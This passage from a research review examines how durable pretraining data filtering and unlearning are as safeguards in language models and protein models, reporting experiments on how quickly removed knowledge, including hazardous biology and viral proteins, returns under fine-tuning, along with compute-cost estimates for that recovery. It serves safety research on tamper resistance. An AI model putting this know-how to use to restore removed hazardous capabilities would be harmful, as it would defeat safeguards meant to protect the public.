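Unlearned knowledge can also return without any target data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal found the same contrast in chess. They resumed training models that had unlearned how to escape check, using data without any in-check moves. Within 12 steps, models unlearned by raising the loss on those moves assigned 81% to 91% of the relevant probability to legal replies. In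 models that had never trained on the skill, that share changed by less than three percentage points.

When the in-check moves did return, models that had never trained on them needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. The ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7 for matching verbs to subjects in web text, but there the removal methods had left much of the skill in place.

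These results favor filtering, but only to the extent that the filter keeps the target out. Marosi and Antal also tested small chess models that had trained on 3% of the in-check moves. These models later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as models that had trained on none (95% interval 0.21 to 0.31). The estimate comes from just two models, but a fourfold reduction is large for so little text. Target documents hidden in substitute data could therefore teach a model some of the subject directly and also make the rest faster to learn.

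### How general progress lowers the cost

Relearning a removed skill also takes fewer tokens as a model improves at everything else. Marosi and Antal trained models of chess, web text and written chemical formulas without examples of a particular skill, then restored the examples at different points in training. They measured how many tokens each model needed to reach a set level of the skill, as a share of the number a new model of the same size would need.

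The cost depended mainly on how good an ordinary model would be at the same stage. Take a model that trained on all the examples and has the same background loss, the loss on everything outside the withheld skill. Its surplus, s, is how far it exceeds the level that the filtered model has to reach:

s = logit(ordinary model's competence) − logit(required level)

One extra logit multiplies the odds by 2.72. When s is zero or more, a single line fitted to all three kinds of model gives

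share from scratch = 10^(−0.53 − 0.97s).

Suppose the required level is 60%.

| Ordinary model's competence at the same stage | Surplus | Predicted share from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 30% |
| 80% | 1 | 3.2% |
| 92% | 2 | 0.34% |

Each additional logit makes relearning about ten times faster. Separate fits gave factors of 13 for chess, 8 for web text and 4 for chemical formulas. Individual results typically differed from the combined fit by a factor of about two, so the formula gives only order-of-magnitude estimates.

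When the ordinary model would not yet have reached the required level, the filtered model first had to make the missing general progress. It then acquired the skill at about the same stage as an ordinary model would have.

The same pattern held in 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained to predict the names of capital cities. Marosi and Antal restored those predictions at six points in each of two training runs. Neither model reached the required level from the three earliest points. From the last three, one model needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the tokens needed when starting from scratch, and the other 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

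Much of the speedup in relearning must come from related knowledge that fits the missing skill, not just from a better model learning any new rule faster. The researchers tested this with a control rule, which they made by scrambling the names of the moves in every reply to check, always in the same way. For a new model, the scrambled rule and the real one took numbers of tokens within 6% of each other to learn. For models already trained on the rest of chess, the scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real one. The researchers also scrambled which city belongs to which country in one of the two training runs on capitals. Relearning then took 12 times as much training at the last point in the run, compared with 1.3 times from scratch.

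The result for capitals needs some caution because the names stayed in the text as context. The model may have learned something about which city goes with which country from reading them, which a document filter would have prevented.

### A programming language that came back quickly

Marosi and Antal also tested a real document filter on the programming language Rust. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Rust documents cut to 3% of their usual share. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. When they continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text, it closed half the gap after 9.4 million tokens, only about 21,000 of which were Rust. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same accuracy, so relearning took 2.1% as many.

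The 2.1% figure leaves out the 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter let through and the model trained on during the filtered stage. Counting them raises the share to 28%. More than nine tenths of the Rust text behind the recovery was therefore already in the filtered corpus.

However, the documents the filter missed don't fully explain the fast relearning. Eleven of 12 smaller models, each trained without documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese, closed half of the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% as many tokens on the subject as an unfiltered model had needed.

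The large model also recovered the ability to write programs that compile. Before Rust text was restored to its training data, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After 500 million tokens of ordinary text, the figures were 37% and 41%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resist 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Marosi and Antal measure relearning data as a share of pretraining. Those 305 million tokens equal 0.055% of the 550 billion in O'Brien and colleagues' training runs, while the Rust model received an amount equal to up to 13% of its own training tokens. If this is the right comparison, O'Brien and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a recovery.

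The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Rust model had trained on only about 3.9 billion tokens, so any further training would be large by comparison. It also reverses if we count only text about the target. The Rust model's 500 million tokens contained about 1.1 million tokens of Rust, while O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics.

It would be fairer to measure the fine-tuning data as a share of the target text the unfiltered model read, but this requires knowing how much it read. O'Brien and colleagues' lightest filter removed 0.9% of pretraining documents and 2.0% of annealing documents. If these documents were of average length and all about the target, they contained about 5.5 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning data was about 5.5% of that. In Marosi and Antal's smaller models, a share of that size was often enough to close half of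 the gap.

So the amount of data probably can't explain the whole difference, and the kind of knowledge may matter more. Rust has a regular grammar and shares many ideas with other programming languages, which a filtered model can still study. The WMDP-Bio questions cover hundreds of separate facts, and a model can't learn a fact from papers that don't contain it. O'Brien and colleagues also used the same fine-tuning settings for every model, while both Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, searched for the settings that restored each model fastest. A similar search might have made O'Brien and colleagues' models look less resistant.

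### Why tests at release can't settle durability

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to estimate how fast it would relearn the removed knowledge, without having to fine-tune it to find out. The target score is a poor guide. Marosi and Antal looked at 207 cases in which the model had almost none of the skill when its examples were reintroduced. For pairs of these models, the target score correctly predicted which one would relearn faster 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The surplus predicted it correctly 85% of the time.

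Glarou and Jaggi compared shared and separate optimizer records. The shared record left the model with a far higher medical loss, but both versions needed about 1.6 times as many tokens to relearn the removed knowledge as a model trained with filtering alone.

Even proof that a model contains no information from the removed documents would not be enough. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* contains a theorem about this. Suppose H is a random set of harmful documents, drawn independently of the safe ones, and W is the set of weights that results from training on the safe documents alone. The mutual information I(H; W) measures how much the weights reveal about which harmful documents were drawn. After complete filtering,

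I(H; W) = 0, and I(H; T(W)) = 0 for any fixed, reversible transformation T.

A model trained without H has no information about H. Applying a reversible transformation to the model doesn't change this, because such a transformation neither adds nor destroys information. But it can change how strongly the model's outputs respond to each training step. Two models can therefore both have zero information about H and still learn from it at different speeds, so having zero information doesn't guarantee that relearning will take some minimum amount of training.

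The theorem covers only the documents that the developer excluded. A model can learn a lot about the same subject from safe text and still satisfy the theorem. Even a perfect filter would therefore not make all substitutes equally durable, and a developer would have to fine-tune the resulting models to compare their durability.

### Protein models and the effect of size

The most detailed measurements of the effort needed to relearn removed knowledge come from protein language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of amino acid sequences, after filtering viral proteins out of the training data. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their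 close relatives, which made up 4.8%.

The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all trained for the same number of steps on about 315 billion tokens, so the filtered models saw more non-viral proteins in place of the viral ones. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, while the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008. In this case, the extra training on non-viral proteins brought almost no visible benefit.

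Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins and measured how much computation each needed to match an unfiltered model. The table gives results for the widest filter on one large group of viral proteins. The values are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Compute to recover, in exaFLOPs |
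|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 |

The most expensive recovery would cost $47 to $79 in rented computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50. Both estimates assume that someone already has the right data and knows how to use it. Most protein sequences are public, but collecting good text on a hazardous subject may be far harder than paying for the computation.

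Filtered models sometimes recovered lost performance without training on the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap on a prediction task for viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect from ordinary Wikipedia text, but that text was much less related to the knowledge they were targeting.

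Maiwald and colleagues report that recovery takes a larger share of pretraining as models grow, while Rathi and Radford found that it takes a smaller one. Part of this disagreement is arithmetic. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining tokens, as Glarou and Jaggi did, and Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same number. Glarou and Jaggi's figures make the effect easy to see:

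| Parameters | Filtering: tokens | Filtering: share of pretraining | With suppression: tokens | With suppression: share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.006% | 0.39 million | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.003% | 0.47 million | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.001% | 1.58 million | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

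With filtering alone, the number of tokens needed to relearn the knowledge hardly changed, but as a share of pretraining it fell about twelvefold because pretraining became nine times longer. With suppression, the number of tokens rose more than fivefold, while the share fell slightly. The difficulty of restoring the knowledge depends on the tokens and computation required, so the share of pretraining is a poor measure of it.

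The computation the protein models needed to relearn the removed knowledge rose in absolute terms with model size, at least at first. Maiwald and colleagues explain that larger models learned faster per step but had lost more to filtering, so they had more to relearn. It is less clear whether the number of tokens needed kept rising at the top of the range. The largest model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token as the 650-million-parameter model. Dividing its total computation by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs, which includes the smaller model's entire range of 4.1 to 4.6. The researchers also trained each model only once.

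### What this implies for substitute data

No one has compared relearning after different substitutes while keeping the filter the same. But if the relation between general ability and relearning effort holds for ordinary knowledge, a substitute that improves the model overall should have the drawback of making the removed subject easier to relearn.

The formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If a better substitute raised the surplus by 0.1 logits, relearning would take 20% less training. A rise of 0.5 logits would reduce it by 67%. The smaller figure is probably more realistic, because most filters remove so little text that the choice of substitute can barely change general performance. These estimates are inferred from experiments that varied how long a model trained but did not vary the text.

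Shilov and colleagues' two filters come closest to a direct test, because the narrow one kept the articles on adjacent subjects that the broad one replaced with general text. With those articles kept, relearning took 325 steps instead of 350, or 7% fewer. These figures and the 50 steps for RMU are all multiples of 25, so the difference could be a single interval between tests. This looks like a small loss of resistance to relearning given how much more adjacent knowledge the narrow filter preserved, although the model had only 254 million parameters and a larger one might gain more from related text.

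If long pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, general progress might instead make the removed knowledge harder to relearn. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a well-known paper, compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained for longer was up to 3% worse at that task and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

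Springer and colleagues' explanation suggests otherwise. In controlled experiments with much smaller models, the same change to the parameters did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning is one such change, so it destroys more of what a heavily trained model already knows. The damage was usually greater to the model's other knowledge than to the task it was fine-tuned on. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining eventually worsened the loss on general web text for four of six fine-tuning tasks, but worsened performance on the task itself for only two.

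Springer and colleagues also measured a model's quality after fine-tuning, while the cost relation concerns the data needed to reach a fixed level. A model could reach that level quickly and still end up worse. In their tests, OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2,500 tokens per parameter, whereas the web-text models behind the cost relation were trained on at most 64. O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on about 80, and 7-billion-parameter models in Springer and colleagues' tests showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or more than 400 per parameter. Overtraining is therefore unlikely to have affected the filtered models in these studies. A refill doesn't make it more likely, because it keeps the training run at its original length.

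A more complete measure would count the tokens a model needs to relearn the target without losing more than a set amount of general ability. In Maiwald and colleagues' model with 650 million parameters, relearning closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 in the loss on viral proteins and raised the loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. The damage to general ability therefore did little to protect the removed knowledge in that model.
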